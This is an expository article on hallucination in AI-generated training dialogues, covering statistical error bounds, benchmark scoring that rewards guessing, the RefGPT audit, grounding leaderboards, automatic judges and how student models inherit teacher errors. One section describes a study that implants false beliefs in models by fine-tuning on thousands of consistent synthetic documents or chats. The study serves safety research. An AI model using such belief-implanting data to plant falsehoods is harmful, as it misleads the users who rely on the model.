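For a whole set of such facts, Kalai and colleagues prove that, again with at least 99% probability,

err ≥ s − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where N is the number of training examples, |E| is the smallest number of wrong answers to any question, and s is the singleton rate, meaning the number of questions answered exactly once in training, divided by N. If s is 20%, |E| is 364, N is 100 million and the model is calibrated, the minimum is 20% − 0.5% − 1.5%, or 18%. With a million examples, it falls to about 8%. They also describe a calibrated method whose error rate would be at most about 20% in the larger case, so no proof could guarantee a much higher rate for every calibrated model.

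Training examples that answer "I don't know" count towards N but not as singletons. Filtering them out therefore raises the singleton rate and the minimum error rate of a model that fits the remaining data closely. Evol-Instruct's rule about the word "sorry" probably removes such examples.

### Objections to the statistical argument

Perhaps the most important objection is that a model doesn't have to be calibrated. Pretraining pushes a model toward calibration, because if δ isn't 0, scaling the probabilities above the threshold up or down would reduce the loss. But teachers are chat models, and training after pretraining can undo calibration, as it did for GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions. Kalai and colleagues say that hallucination is inevitable only for base models. A program that answered from a fixed database and otherwise replied "I don't know" would never hallucinate. Miao and Kearns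 (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, reduced hallucination by deliberately miscalibrating models so that they put more probability on facts they had learned well.

Miao and Kearns also found that the numerical relationship between hallucination, once-only facts and miscalibration varied widely with the model and the data. The formula is therefore poorly suited to predicting a particular teacher's error rate, especially since miscalibration depends on the true distribution of facts, which researchers often can't observe. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) cites Miao and Kearns's simulations as evidence that more once-only facts lead to more hallucination, as the formula predicts.

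The proof also requires unseen statements to be about equally likely to be true. Real facts are more predictable. A model that has never read about Kelder Point can still infer that its lighthouse is more likely to date from 1874 than from 1574, and so make fewer errors. *Innovation* (2026) shows that a weaker version of this assumption isn't enough for a large corpus. Without the full assumption, Kalai and Vempala's bound becomes uninformative once the number of training documents exceeds roughly the number of unseen candidate statements for each true one.

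More data helps in principle. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) argues that enough good data and a suitable algorithm can make the probability of hallucination negligible. It responds to a different argument, from computability theory, but repeating facts in the training data would also lower the singleton rate. However, Kalai and Vempala note that in many natural datasets the share of items that appear only once stays constant as the dataset grows, and that developers work hard to remove duplicates.

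The theory also leaves some well-known errors unexplained. Titles of publications usually appear many times online, so Kalai and Vempala see no statistical reason for models to invent them. Yet when Kalai and colleagues asked three chatbots for the title of Kalai's dissertation, all three gave a wrong one. The models may be too small to store every title, or may have learned the titles badly. The proofs also assume that training text contains no false statements. Real training text does contain some, so real error rates may be higher than the minimum they establish.

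### Why chat models guess

A chat model can decline to answer, so its developers' choices affect how often it guesses. Kalai and colleagues asked the chat model DeepSeek-V3 three times for Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all wrong.

They blame the way developers test models. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a model's best guess has a probability c of being right, guessing earns c points on average and declining earns 0, so even a 1-in-365 guess at a birthday is worth making. Of ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine scored answers this way. They propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence is above some threshold t, and subtracting t/(1 − t) points for each mistake. The average score for guessing is then

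c − (1 − c) · t/(1 − t)

which is positive only when c is greater than t. With t at 0.9, a mistake costs 9 points, and a guess with an 80% chance of being right loses one point on average.

The arithmetic shows that common tests reward guessing, but not how much of any model's guessing those tests caused, because developers also train on other signals. Still, current models differ so much in how often they guess that guessing can't be a fixed property of the technology.

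Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models, measures guessing with a test of factual recall. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, introduced it with 6,000 questions on 42 topics. In October 2026 the company dropped the questions that had become too easy and those it had made public, and added new ones, as Artificial Analysis (2026) reports. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines the hallucination rate as:

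incorrect / (incorrect + partly correct + not attempted)

This formula leaves out correct answers, so the rate is the share of questions a model answered wrongly among those it didn't answer correctly, not the share of all its answers that were false. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gives a rate of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra at its maximum effort setting. The table shows three other models from Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026). The last column and the accuracy of Claude Opus 5.5 are derived from the published scores.

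| Model | Hallucination rate | Correct answers, share of all questions | Wrong answers, share of all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 (maximum effort) | 50% | about 65% | about 17% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high effort) | 11% | 58% | about 5% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (high effort) | 4% | 48% | about 2% |

Claude Opus 5.5 answered more questions correctly than either Gemini model but also gave more wrong answers. The effort setting also affects the rate, which was only 4% for Gemini 4 Carbon at medium effort. A model can have a low rate without much knowledge. The small model LFM3-1.7B had a rate of 8%, according to Artificial Analysis.

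These figures don't translate directly into error rates for generated dialogues. The questions are deliberately hard, and a teacher writing a dialogue can often choose which facts to mention. But a prompt for a long, detailed answer may make a teacher less likely to write "I don't know" than it is in a quiz.

### From one claim to a whole dialogue

Even a teacher that is rarely wrong about any single claim can produce many dialogues with errors. If each claim is false with probability p and the errors are independent, the chance that a dialogue of n claims contains at least one is

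1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a teacher gets 2% of its claims wrong and the errors are independent, a dialogue with 30 claims has a 45% chance of containing at least one error. Thirty claims take up only about seven sentences at the number of claims per sentence reported by Min and colleagues. With 200 claims, the chance rises to 98%. To keep 95% of the 30-claim dialogues free of errors, the teacher could get no more than about one claim in 585 wrong.

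Errors within a dialogue are unlikely to be independent, because the claims share a subject. Suppose that 80% of dialogues are about familiar subjects, where the teacher gets 0.5% of claims wrong, and 20% are about obscure ones, where it gets 8% wrong. The average error rate is still 2%, or 0.6 false claims per dialogue, but only 30% of dialogues contain an error, because the errors are concentrated in the obscure ones.

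Errors are not independent when a later turn builds on an earlier mistake. If the assistant wrongly dates the lighthouse to 1847, the simulated user might ask how people built lighthouses in the 1840s, and the assistant might then describe the wrong methods. Suppose each claim has a 2% chance of being false until the first error and a 20% chance afterwards. The chance of at least one error in 30 claims is still 45%, because the higher rate applies only after the first error. But the average number of false claims rises from 0.6 to 1.9, or 6.4% of all claims. A researcher who applied the formula for independent errors to that 6.4% would predict that 86% of dialogues contain an error, almost twice the true share.

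*RefGPT* attributes the lower accuracy of Baize-style dialogues to their having several turns. But in its comparison, these dialogues contained errors only slightly more often than single answers did. If errors had occurred independently in each turn, the gap would have been much larger, so either the errors were strongly correlated or the later turns made few claims.

### What a reference text should change

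With the Kelder Point passage in its prompt, the teacher can read the date instead of recalling it, so the date's frequency in its training text no longer matters. Kalai and Vempala find no clear statistical argument that a model must make errors when it has a source text, because a checker could compare the answer with the source and remove every mismatch. If a reference text reduced p from 2% to 0.1%, the share of 30-claim dialogues with an error would fall from 45% to 3%.

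The teacher can still misread the reference text. In one example from *RefGPT*, the reference says that the basketball player R. J. Hampton Jr. announced a transfer to another school but then decided to return to his old one. The generated dialogue says that he transferred.

The teacher model is also likely to embellish when the document doesn't answer the question, as with the children who wanted to see inside the lighthouse. It then has to decline or rely on memory again. Kalai and colleagues point out that ordinary scoring still rewards a guess when a document search doesn't find an answer.

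Errors that come from a reference text can be more consistent than errors made from memory. If a page misdates the lighthouse and the developer generates ten dialogues from it, all ten may give the same wrong year, whereas a teacher guessing from memory might have given several different years.

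## Audits: how many generated dialogues contain false statements

A teacher model that copies its facts from a document should write far fewer false statements than one that recalls them. *RefGPT* tested this by generating dialogues on the same subjects with and without a document, then checking them for errors. About half of the dialogues written without a document contained at least one factual error, compared with one in forty of those written with one. The gap is probably too large to be an artifact, but the exact rates depend on what the checkers counted as an error and how often they were right.

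### The RefGPT comparison

The developers selected 1,000 passages from Wikipedia. For each one, GPT-4 wrote a question that could be answered from the passage, either directly or by inference. GPT-3.5-turbo then generated a dialogue on each passage's subject using each of three methods. For Self-Instruct, the prompt followed Alpaca's version and gave three question-and-answer pairs from other passages, followed by the new question. For Baize, GPT-3.5-turbo took the question as the topic of a conversation with itself. For RefGPT, GPT-3.5-turbo received the passage.

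To check the results, GPT-4 received each dialogue together with its passage, explained its assessment and then gave a verdict on the whole dialogue. The developers supplied the passage so that GPT-4 wouldn't have to rely on its own memory, which could also be wrong. Two people checked 50 English dialogues from each method in the same way. The scores are the percentage of dialogues without a factual error:

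| Method | Checked by people (50 dialogues) | Checked by GPT-4 (1,000 dialogues) |
|---|---|---|
| Self-Instruct | 54.0 | 50.2 |
| Baize | 50.0 | 47.2 |
| RefGPT | 98.0 | 97.5 |

One of the Self-Instruct failures is GPT-3.5-turbo's answer about the judges in the fifth series of *Britain's Got Talent*. The answer listed Piers Morgan, who had left the year before, and Kelly Brook, who wasn't on the panel. It omitted two actual judges, David Hasselhoff and Michael McIntyre. It also included the claim that guest judges had replaced Brook after six days of filming, a detail specific enough to seem researched.

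The human scores are imprecise because they cover only 50 dialogues per method. If 49 of 50 dialogues are free of errors, the true rate could be from about 89% to nearly 100%. For Self-Instruct's 27 of 50, the range is about 40% to 67%. These ranges are far apart, so the human check shows that the passage made a large difference. It's much less clear that Baize is worse than Self-Instruct, since a 3-point gap between two sets of 1,000 dialogues could easily be due to chance.

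The scoring probably understates how much a reference passage helps, because a single error fails a whole dialogue and longer dialogues have more chances to fail. In the published datasets, RefGPT-Fact's answers are about six times as long as those in Baize's Quora dialogues. If the audited dialogues differed in the same way, RefGPT's dialogues contained many more claims and still failed far less often.

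### What GPT-4 counted as an error

GPT-4 compared every dialogue with a passage that only RefGPT's dialogues were based on. It might therefore mark a true statement written from memory as wrong because the passage described the subject differently. This seems to have happened in a Baize dialogue about Scoat Fell, a mountain in the English Lake District. The assistant placed it in the Wasdale area, and GPT-4 marked that as wrong because the passage places it at the head of the Mosedale Horseshoe, with its back to Ennerdale. The two descriptions are compatible, and the passage also mentions a path from Wasdale.

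GPT-4 also rejected the assistant's routes up Scoat Fell because they weren't the ones in the passage. Of GPT-4's two reasons, only this one justified failing the dialogue, since one of the routes was the Brown Tongue path, which leads towards Scafell Pike.

A Baize dialogue about an edible morel shows the opposite problem. The assistant described the mushroom's flavour as nutty, earthy and slightly smoky, and recommended butter and herbs. The part of the passage printed in the paper doesn't mention flavour, yet GPT-4 found no errors. It seems to have checked mainly for contradictions and accepted additions that sounded right.

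This leniency is fairer to the methods that had no passage, but a false statement in any of the three sets could pass if the passage didn't cover the matter. The claim about children climbing the tower at Kelder Point would probably have passed. The scores are best read as the share of dialogues that don't contradict a Wikipedia passage, which is a weaker standard than full support and a proxy for truth only where Wikipedia is right.

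Some of the errors that remain in RefGPT's dialogues are misreadings of the reference text. In one dialogue, the basketball player R. J. Hampton Jr. transfers to a new school, although the passage says he called the transfer off. The dialogue adds that he "continued to excel and earn multiple honors" there. The honours may come from elsewhere in the article, but he can't have earned them at a school he never joined. The teacher model missed half a sentence, then based a second false claim on the first. A better source wouldn't have helped, because the passage was correct.

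### What the comparison left out

The RefGPT paper doesn't score UltraChat, because UltraChat's code wasn't public at the time of the test. UltraChat would have been the most informative comparison, because its answers to questions about the world are much closer in length to RefGPT's and ChatGPT wrote them without a reference text.

GPT-3.5-turbo wrote the audited dialogues, while GPT-4 wrote the released RefGPT dialogues and may well have misread fewer passages. As a stronger model, GPT-4 would probably also have made fewer errors from memory, so the gap between the methods might have been smaller with GPT-4. The audit didn't use Baidu Baike, the source for the Chinese half of RefGPT-Fact, and RefGPT-Code would need a different kind of check.

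The scores also don't measure the error rates of the Alpaca and Baize datasets, where the share of flawed dialogues is probably lower than the half that GPT-4 found in this audit. Every question in the audit asked for facts from a Wikipedia passage, and some passages were about subjects as minor as a single Lake District fell. Many of Alpaca's requests need few facts or none, and Baize's topics came from questions people had asked on Quora and Stack Overflow.

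If the 2.5% error rate did apply to RefGPT-Fact, 2,500 of its 100,000 dialogues would contain a factual error. With sampling error alone, the number could range from about 1,700 to 3,700. At Baize's error rate, it would be 52,800. Most claims in a flawed dialogue are probably true. If a typical dialogue makes 150 claims and each flawed dialogue contains a single false one, about one claim in 6,000 is false at the 2.5% rate.

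RefGPT's developers didn't train a student on any of these dialogues, and an audit alone can't show how many of the errors a student would repeat, or whether training on the cleaner set would make its answers more accurate. A developer can still use an audit to count and classify the errors in the training data, and use the results to choose between methods or find passages that need correcting.

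### Short and untidy references

The developers ran two more tests, again with 1,000 dialogues from GPT-3.5-turbo for each setting and GPT-4 as the judge. Each dialogue had three turns with 300-word answers, so a full-length reference had 900 words. In one test they shortened the reference, and in the other they added meaningless HTML tags to it, the formatting code that often remains when a program copies text from a web page.

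| Reference given to GPT-3.5-turbo | Dialogues free of errors (%) |
|---|---|
| Full length, no noise | 96.5 |
| Half length, no noise | 96.2 |
| Quarter length, no noise | 97.3 |
| Full length, 10% HTML noise | 96.2 |
| Full length, 20% HTML noise | 94.8 |

Shortening the reference to about 225 words did no visible harm because GPT-3.5-turbo did not follow the required word counts and wrote shorter dialogues. But shorter dialogues also make fewer claims, which should raise the score even if the error rate per claim stays the same. If errors are independent and the dialogues shrank as much as the references did, to a quarter of their claims, an unchanged error rate per claim would have raised the score from 96.5 to about 99.1. The score rose only to 97.3, so under these assumptions the error rate per claim was about three times as high as with a full-length reference.

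This calculation only shows a possible problem, because *RefGPT* doesn't report the new dialogue lengths and the difference between 96.5 and 97.3 could be due to chance. Still, if the dialogues shrank by more than about a quarter, the rate of false statements per claim would have gone up. The test suggests that a short reference doesn't make whole dialogues less reliable when the teacher is free to write less. A teacher that followed the word counts strictly might do worse.

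With 20% noise, the number of flawed dialogues per thousand rose from 35 to 52, a difference of borderline statistical significance. HTML tags make a passage harder to read but don't change its facts. This audit couldn't have detected a wrong date copied from a page, since GPT-4 would have found the same date in the passage.

### Checks of other datasets

The researcher who reviewed 200 Self-Instruct examples accepted 58% of the outputs. The closeness of this figure to the 54.0 and 50.2 that Self-Instruct scored in the RefGPT audit is largely a coincidence. GPT-3 wrote the earlier examples, which included tasks such as classification and rewriting. An output could fail because it didn't do what the request asked, so the 42% that failed include answers with no false statement. With one reviewer and 200 examples, the true acceptance rate could be anywhere from about 51% to 65%.

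Annotators judged 73.1% of the answers in Lee and colleagues' grounded dialogues correct, a worse result than RefGPT's, although both teachers had documents to read. But Lee and colleagues' teacher often had to combine several passages, and giving a correct answer is a harder test than not contradicting a single passage. Errors in the checking may also explain some of the difference, because the annotators often disagreed.

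These results can't be combined into a general error rate for instruction data because they come from different teachers, tasks and definitions of failure. The RefGPT comparison held the teacher and the subjects constant and varied the method, so the difference it found between methods is more informative than any of the individual rates.

### Grounded writing in newer models

Tests of newer models give an idea of how reliably a teacher can now keep to a document. *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (Jacovi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduced a test of long answers based on documents. People wrote the requests, for example to summarise a medical study or explain how window-cleaning robots work. Each request comes with a document of up to 32,000 tokens and an instruction to use only that document. An answer passes only if the document supports every claim that needs support.

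Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues (2025), in *The FACTS Leaderboard*, kept these requests and introduced new judges. An answer also fails if it doesn't properly address the request, which stops a model from earning a high score with safe, empty sentences. The same paper includes a test of recall, in which models answer short factual questions without a document. Its results from December 2025 allow a comparison of the two abilities:

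| Model | Passed with a document (%) | Correct from memory (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 74.2 | 63.2 |
| GPT-5 | 69.6 | 55.8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 69.0 | 76.4 |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 62.1 | 30.6 |
| GPT-5.1 | 50.0 | 43.2 |
| o3 | 36.2 | 57.1 |

The order of the models is more useful than the difference between the columns, which measure different things, so a higher number on the left doesn't mean that a document helped. Gemini 3 Pro recalled much more than Gemini 2.5 Pro but was no better at keeping to a document, and o3 ranked third of the six on recall but last on grounding. A developer who wants a teacher for grounded dialogues therefore shouldn't choose one by its recall score.

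The best of these models failed on about 26% of requests, roughly ten times the failure rate of GPT-3.5-turbo in the RefGPT audit. But the FACTS documents can be many times longer than RefGPT's references, the requests come from people instead of from the text, and an unsupported addition counts as a failure even if it contradicts nothing. The higher rate therefore doesn't mean that models have become worse at copying from a passage. A RefGPT dialogue in which the model compared Joomla with WordPress from memory could fail under the FACTS rules.

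Vectara, a company that sells software for detecting hallucinations, measures how often models hallucinate when summarising articles. In late 2025 it replaced its 1,000 test articles with more than 7,700 longer and harder ones on subjects including law, medicine and finance. Vectara instructs the models to use only the passage and not to make inferences. Refusals don't count towards the hallucination rate, but Vectara reports separately how often each model answered.

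Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small and cheap model, had the lowest rate, at 3.3%. Gemini 3 Pro was at 13.6%, and GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Grok 4 and DeepSeek-R1 were all above 10%. Most of the models with high rates write out long reasoning before they answer. This may make them more likely to add their own conclusions, which the prompt forbids even when they are correct. Rates also rose with the length and complexity of the article, which is a reason to give a teacher model short, plain passages where possible.

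### How automatic judges work and where they err

All these rates depend on software that decides whether a document supports an answer. FACTS uses a general language model, which receives the document, the request and the answer, and labels the whole answer as grounded or not. Vectara uses HHEM, a model trained for this one task, which scores each summary between 0 and 1. Any summary that scores below 0.5 counts as a hallucination.

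The choice of judge can change the result as much as the choice of model. LLM Stats' *FACTS Grounding* lists scores of 87.8% for a preview version of Gemini 2.5 Pro and 85.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, apparently from the original judges. Cheng and colleagues tested almost the same models on the same requests, but with newer judges and a revised judging prompt, and got 74.2% and 69.9%, which roughly doubled the failure rates.

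*Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025), by researchers from Vectara and three universities, examines the difficulties of relying on HHEM. (RAG, or retrieval-augmented generation, means that a search program supplies the documents.) Its alternative, FaithJudge, is a language model that sees examples of summaries annotated by people before it judges a new one. According to *EMNLP 2025 FaithJudge Poster* (2025), FaithJudge found hallucinations in 6.65% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's summaries and 20.74% of Qwen2.5-72B's. In two other tests of grounded writing, Gemini 2.5 Pro had failure rates of about 12% and 26%.

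To see how often its judges were right, Cheng and colleagues compared them with people on 320 answers. They report percentages, from which it is possible to work out the number of answers in each group:

| | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Answers the judge marked as ungrounded | 75 | 115 |
| Of these, ungrounded according to people | 33 | 46 |
| Ungrounded answers the judge missed | 35 | 22 |

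People marked 68 of the answers as ungrounded. Gemini 2.5 Flash marked 75, a similar total, but it missed half of the answers that people had marked and wrongly marked others that people had accepted. GPT-5 caught about two thirds of the answers that people had marked but raised even more false alarms. More than half of the answers that each judge rejected were acceptable to people. Filtering a dataset with either judge would therefore remove more good dialogues than bad ones and still leave many bad ones.

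If a judge's mistakes were the same everywhere, a researcher could correct for them. Let t be the true share of ungrounded answers, s the share of those that the judge catches, and a the share of grounded answers that it rejects by mistake. The judge then reports a rate of

r = s · t + a · (1 − t), which gives t = (r − a)/(s − a)

Averaged over the two judges, s is 0.58 and a is 0.22. Gemini 2.5 Pro's reported failure rate of 25.8% would then correspond to a true rate of about 10%. For o3, which failed 63.8% of the time, the formula gives an impossible 116%. Either the judges' error rates vary from model to model, or many of o3's answers failed because they didn't address the request. The correction to Gemini 2.5 Pro's score is therefore unreliable too.

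Judges also tend to favour their own writing, so Cheng and colleagues used two judges from different developers. The top four models on the grounding test were still Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, which are the two judges and two other Gemini models. That could be because they are the best models. Some of OpenAI's other models scored badly, so GPT-5 didn't favour all of OpenAI's models. This bias matters less in the RefGPT audit, because GPT-3.5-turbo wrote all the dialogues that GPT-4 compared.

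Without a document to check against, a judge also needs to know the facts. In *HAD*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained a model with 14 billion weights to detect eleven kinds of hallucination, including conflicts with the input and conflicts with the world. GPT-4o made most of the training data by inserting errors into answers from existing datasets. The detector correctly judged whether a text contained a hallucination in 89% of test cases. For misremembered facts, however, its F1 score, which combines the share of its detections that were right with the share of errors it caught, was only 36 out of 100. It often labelled these errors as "no hallucination", mainly because it lacked the knowledge to recognise them as false.

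Such a detector can also inherit errors from the data it is supposed to check. For general requests, HAD's developers treated answers from Alpaca as correct, although no human had verified them. If Alpaca contained a wrong date, the detector might have learned to accept it.

RefGPT avoided much of this problem by giving GPT-4 the passage. GPT-4 rejected only 2.5% of the grounded dialogues, so it can't have raised many false alarms on them either. It is harder to tell how many flawed dialogues it missed. If it missed half, as Gemini 2.5 Flash did on the FACTS answers, and raised no false alarms, 5% of the dialogues would be flawed, or 5,000 in a set the size of RefGPT-Fact. The human check found one flawed dialogue in 50, which is compatible with a rate of either 2.5% or 5%.

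## Fine-tuning experiments: what a student takes from its teacher

Researchers fine-tune students on different datasets and test their output to see which of a teacher's habits, facts and errors carry over. In these experiments, students pick up a teacher's style easily but gain much less of its knowledge. A student will also adopt a false statement if thousands of examples repeat it. The effect of errors that appear only once or twice is less clear, though these are probably the most common kind in ordinary generated dialogues.

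### ChatGPT's style without its knowledge

Soon after Alpaca and Vicuna appeared, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) asked in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* how much of ChatGPT's ability such students had really gained. They fine-tuned a GPT-2 model with 1.5 billion weights and two LLaMA models with 7 and 13 billion on between 0.3 million and 150 million tokens of ChatGPT's output. Most of this output came from about 50,000 ShareGPT dialogues, and the rest from a research collection and Discord servers where people chatted with ChatGPT bots.

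About 70 crowd workers then compared the students with ChatGPT on 255 new prompts, without knowing which model had written which answer. They rated about 70% of the best student's answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's. Benchmarks gave a very different picture. The later version of the study, *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary Language Models* (2024), reports these scores on Natural Questions, a test of facts found in Wikipedia, where ChatGPT scored 31:

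| Training data | LLaMA 7B | LLaMA 13B |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 17 | 20 |
| Broad mix of ChatGPT conversations | 10 | 15 |
| ChatGPT's questions and answers in the style of the test | 22 | 27 |

Training on the broad mix made the students worse at this test, and adding more of it did not improve their scores on tests of general knowledge, programming or mathematics. Scores did rise steadily with the size of the base model.

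The drop from 17 to 10 probably overstates the loss of knowledge. Natural Questions requires an exact match with a reference answer, so a correct answer in a chatty sentence can count as wrong, and Gudibande and colleagues suspect a conflict between conversational training and the benchmarks. Format may also explain much of the gain in the last row. For that dataset, they had ChatGPT write 6,000 question-and-answer pairs similar to ten initial ones. A set that small can't contain many of the facts in the test, so the students probably learned to state facts they already knew in the form the test requires.

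Measuring style separately helps explain the crowd workers' ratings. On prompts that ChatGPT answered with a list, the base model also gave a list 13% of the time, and the student trained on the most data did so 81% of the time. ChatGPT itself gave a list again in 83% of second attempts. GPT-4 judged the tone authoritative in 57% of the base model's answers and 98% of the student's. In one example comparing two reinforcement learning methods, the student copied the structure of ChatGPT's answer, with an overview, a list of differences and a summary, but its content was entirely wrong, while ChatGPT's was mostly correct.

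A student can therefore state falsehoods in its teacher's style even when the teacher would answer correctly. Removing every error from the training dialogues wouldn't be enough to make such a student reliable. Gudibande and colleagues conclude that a modest amount of fine-tuning mostly draws out knowledge the model already has. They also warn that training a model to imitate a teacher with more knowledge may lead it to guess. Later experiments on unknown facts tested this directly.

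### What later distillation results changed

The study's measurements have held up better than its title. Its largest dataset had 150 million tokens, its students were weak by current standards, and distillation from strong teachers has since become routine. *Understanding Knowledge Distillation in Post-Training* (Liu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) examined when a teacher helps. Its main student was Llama 3.1 8B, and its data were the 939,000 request-and-answer pairs of Tülu 3. It compared ordinary fine-tuning on those pairs with distillation from a 70-billion-weight teacher trained on the same pairs. During distillation, the student matched the teacher's probabilities for each token, partly on answers it had written itself.

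With 10,000 pairs, distillation beat ordinary fine-tuning by up to 5 points on the average of five benchmarks. The advantage shrank as the data grew, and with the full dataset both methods averaged about 51.5. The teacher had learned from the same examples, so it had little left to add. When Liu and colleagues switched the teacher to Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, which had much broader training, the student's average improved by around 4% even with the full dataset. So a teacher can pass on more than style if it has learned things that aren't in the data.

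They also trained the student on the teacher's finished answers alone, five per request, which is closer to training on generated dialogues. The student averaged 50.5, only a point below the version that used the teacher's probabilities, so discarding the teacher's uncertainty made little difference on these benchmarks. But none of them measures how often the student makes false statements, and "I don't know" answers and close calls between two dates would matter most for that.

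The gap between student and teacher also depended on the ability being tested. The student trained on the full dataset reached 84% and 89% of the teacher's score on the two instruction-following tests, but only 60% of the teacher's score on MMLU-Pro, which requires academic knowledge and reasoning. The teacher was almost nine times as large, so the data can't be the only reason for the gap. Still, the pattern resembles the one from 2023.

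Ichinose and colleagues also found that a student's score depended far more on its base model than on which teacher wrote the answers. They trained three students on three teachers' answers to the same 250,333 requests, and a model judge scored the students on WildBench, a set of real users' requests. With ordinary answers from the teachers, changing the teacher moved a student's score by at most 6 points. Changing the student moved it by 26 to 30 points, although the weakest student was also the smallest.

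The results of their method for suppressing the teacher's recalled knowledge also support their view that this knowledge adds little to such training. In all nine combinations of teacher and student, the student scored higher on WildBench when trained on the altered answers than on ordinary ones. But the judge rated helpfulness and general quality, so a student could have scored higher while making more factual mistakes.

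### When a falsehood transfers

Despite the poor transfer of knowledge, false statements can transfer very well if the data repeat them enough. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tried to implant false facts in models, because control over a model's beliefs could be useful for safety research. One was that professional bakers bake cakes at 450°F (the usual temperature is 350°F).

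The main method fine-tunes Llama 3.3 70B Instruct on a mix of ordinary web text and 40,000 generated documents that all support one false claim. The model then used the claim in tasks that didn't mention it, such as writing code for a smart oven, and usually kept to it when another model argued against it. The method worked less reliably for claims that contradict basic knowledge, such as a false law of gravity.

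In a further test, Slocum and colleagues replaced the documents with conversations between a user and an assistant. A model listed situations in which the false fact might come up, then listed ideas for specific chats, then wrote the chats. In one, a user planning a course for apprentice chefs asks for reading on baking temperatures. The assistant recommends 450°F with great confidence and invents technical reasons for it.

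With the usual mask on the user's messages, training on these chats still implanted the false facts, but less strongly than training on documents. When the loss included the user's messages too, the chats implanted the facts as strongly as the documents did. The reason isn't obvious, since the user never mentions the false temperature in the baking example. The student may benefit from more training text on the subject, or from learning which questions relate to the fact.

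### Scattered errors

These datasets are very different from one that contains accidental errors. Even if RefGPT-Fact contained thousands of flawed dialogues, they would cover many subjects, and a particular wrong date might appear in only one or a few of them. Slocum and colleagues typically needed 2,000 to 10,000 documents about a single fact (1 to 5 million tokens) before the model began to favour the false version.

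Their documents were also consistent with one another. When they revised a set of poor documents to remove inconsistencies and state the false fact more directly, the implanted belief became much stronger. Errors that a teacher makes from memory are often inconsistent, as with DeepSeek-V3's three guesses at a birthday. A student trained on each wrong date only once is unlikely to learn any of them.

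Scattered errors may still matter, for two reasons. First, Slocum and colleagues found that implantation worked best for false answers to which the model already assigned a fairly high probability, and this probability accounted for roughly 60% of the variation between facts on most of their tests. A wrong opening date for an obscure lighthouse is plausible, and the student's training data probably contains nothing that contradicts it, so it might need far fewer repetitions than a wrong baking temperature. The smallest set in the study had 500 documents, so the results don't show what a handful would do. Second, a teacher that has learned a popular misconception will repeat it in many dialogues without anyone planning it.

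A simple model shows why the repetition matters. Cui and Pei (2026), in *How Is Uncertainty Propagated in Knowledge Distillation?*, analyse a student that fits a straight-line relationship (linear regression) to a teacher's noisy answers. If the test questions resemble the training questions, their formula for the student's expected squared error simplifies to

error = B + σ² · p/n + η

Here B is the teacher's systematic error, σ² is the variance of its random errors, p is the number of weights in the student, n is the number of training examples, and η is noise in the test answers. If the student has 10 weights and σ² is 1, random errors add 0.1 to the student's error with 100 examples, but only 0.001 with 10,000. More data doesn't reduce B, because every example repeats the same mistake.

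The comparison with facts is loose. In a regression, every example affects the same few weights, so opposite errors cancel, but a wrong date for Kelder Point doesn't cancel a wrong date for another lighthouse. Averaging is more likely to help when many dialogues cover the same thing, such as a widely known fact that the teacher usually gets right. Cui and Pei also propose training on several teacher answers to the same question, and report that language models hallucinate less with their corrections.

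A researcher could test the effect of scattered errors directly by taking one set of dialogues, correcting the errors in a copy, and training a student on each version. Filtering experiments come close, but they remove suspect examples instead of correcting them, which may change the data in other ways too.

### Quality against quantity

The best-known filtering experiment used Alpaca's data. Chen, Li and colleagues (2023), in *AlpaGasus*, had ChatGPT rate the accuracy of each answer from 0 to 5 and kept those that scored at least 4.5. That left 9,229 of 52,002 examples, or 18%. They fine-tuned LLaMA on the smaller set, with the same settings as Alpaca, and called the model AlpaGasus.

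GPT-4 rated AlpaGasus higher than Alpaca on all four sets of test prompts. Three people compared the 13-billion-weight versions on 160 prompts, and by majority vote AlpaGasus won 63, lost 33 and tied 64. A student trained on 9,000 examples chosen at random did worse than AlpaGasus, so the benefit came from which examples Chen and colleagues kept and not just from having fewer. Students trained on 3,000 or 6,000 of the selected examples did worse than one trained on all 9,229, though about 6,000 were enough to match Alpaca.

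The results for MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, were different:

| Training examples | LLaMA 7B | LLaMA 13B |
|---|---|---|
| 9,000 at random | 36.9 | 45.0 |
| 9,229 selected | 38.8 | 46.1 |
| All 52,002 | 40.9 | 47.9 |

Selection helped when the number of examples was the same, but the full dataset, which included everything ChatGPT had rated as inaccurate, did better still. The differences are small, and multiple-choice questions don't measure how often a student makes things up. Even so, the claim that quality matters more than quantity holds better for judges' preferences than for knowledge.

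It is also uncertain how many false statements the filter removed. ChatGPT rated the answers without a source to check them against, so it could mark down only the mistakes it recognised. A low score could also mean the answer was irrelevant or incomplete. A preference for one student's answers is weak evidence that they are more accurate, as the crowd workers' ratings of ChatGPT's imitators showed.

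Filtering a teacher's answers helps less when the teacher is newer. In 2026 Ichinose and colleagues had each teacher write five answers to every request and kept the one that a judge model rated highest. Students trained on these top-rated answers scored higher on WildBench than students trained on a single ordinary answer in seven of nine combinations, and the average gain over all nine was 1.3 points. On MT-Bench, a smaller test, they scored lower in seven of nine. Answers with suppressed knowledge usually produced better students than the top-rated answers did, although the judge rated them no higher than ordinary ones. A high rating for an answer is therefore a poor guide to its value as training data.

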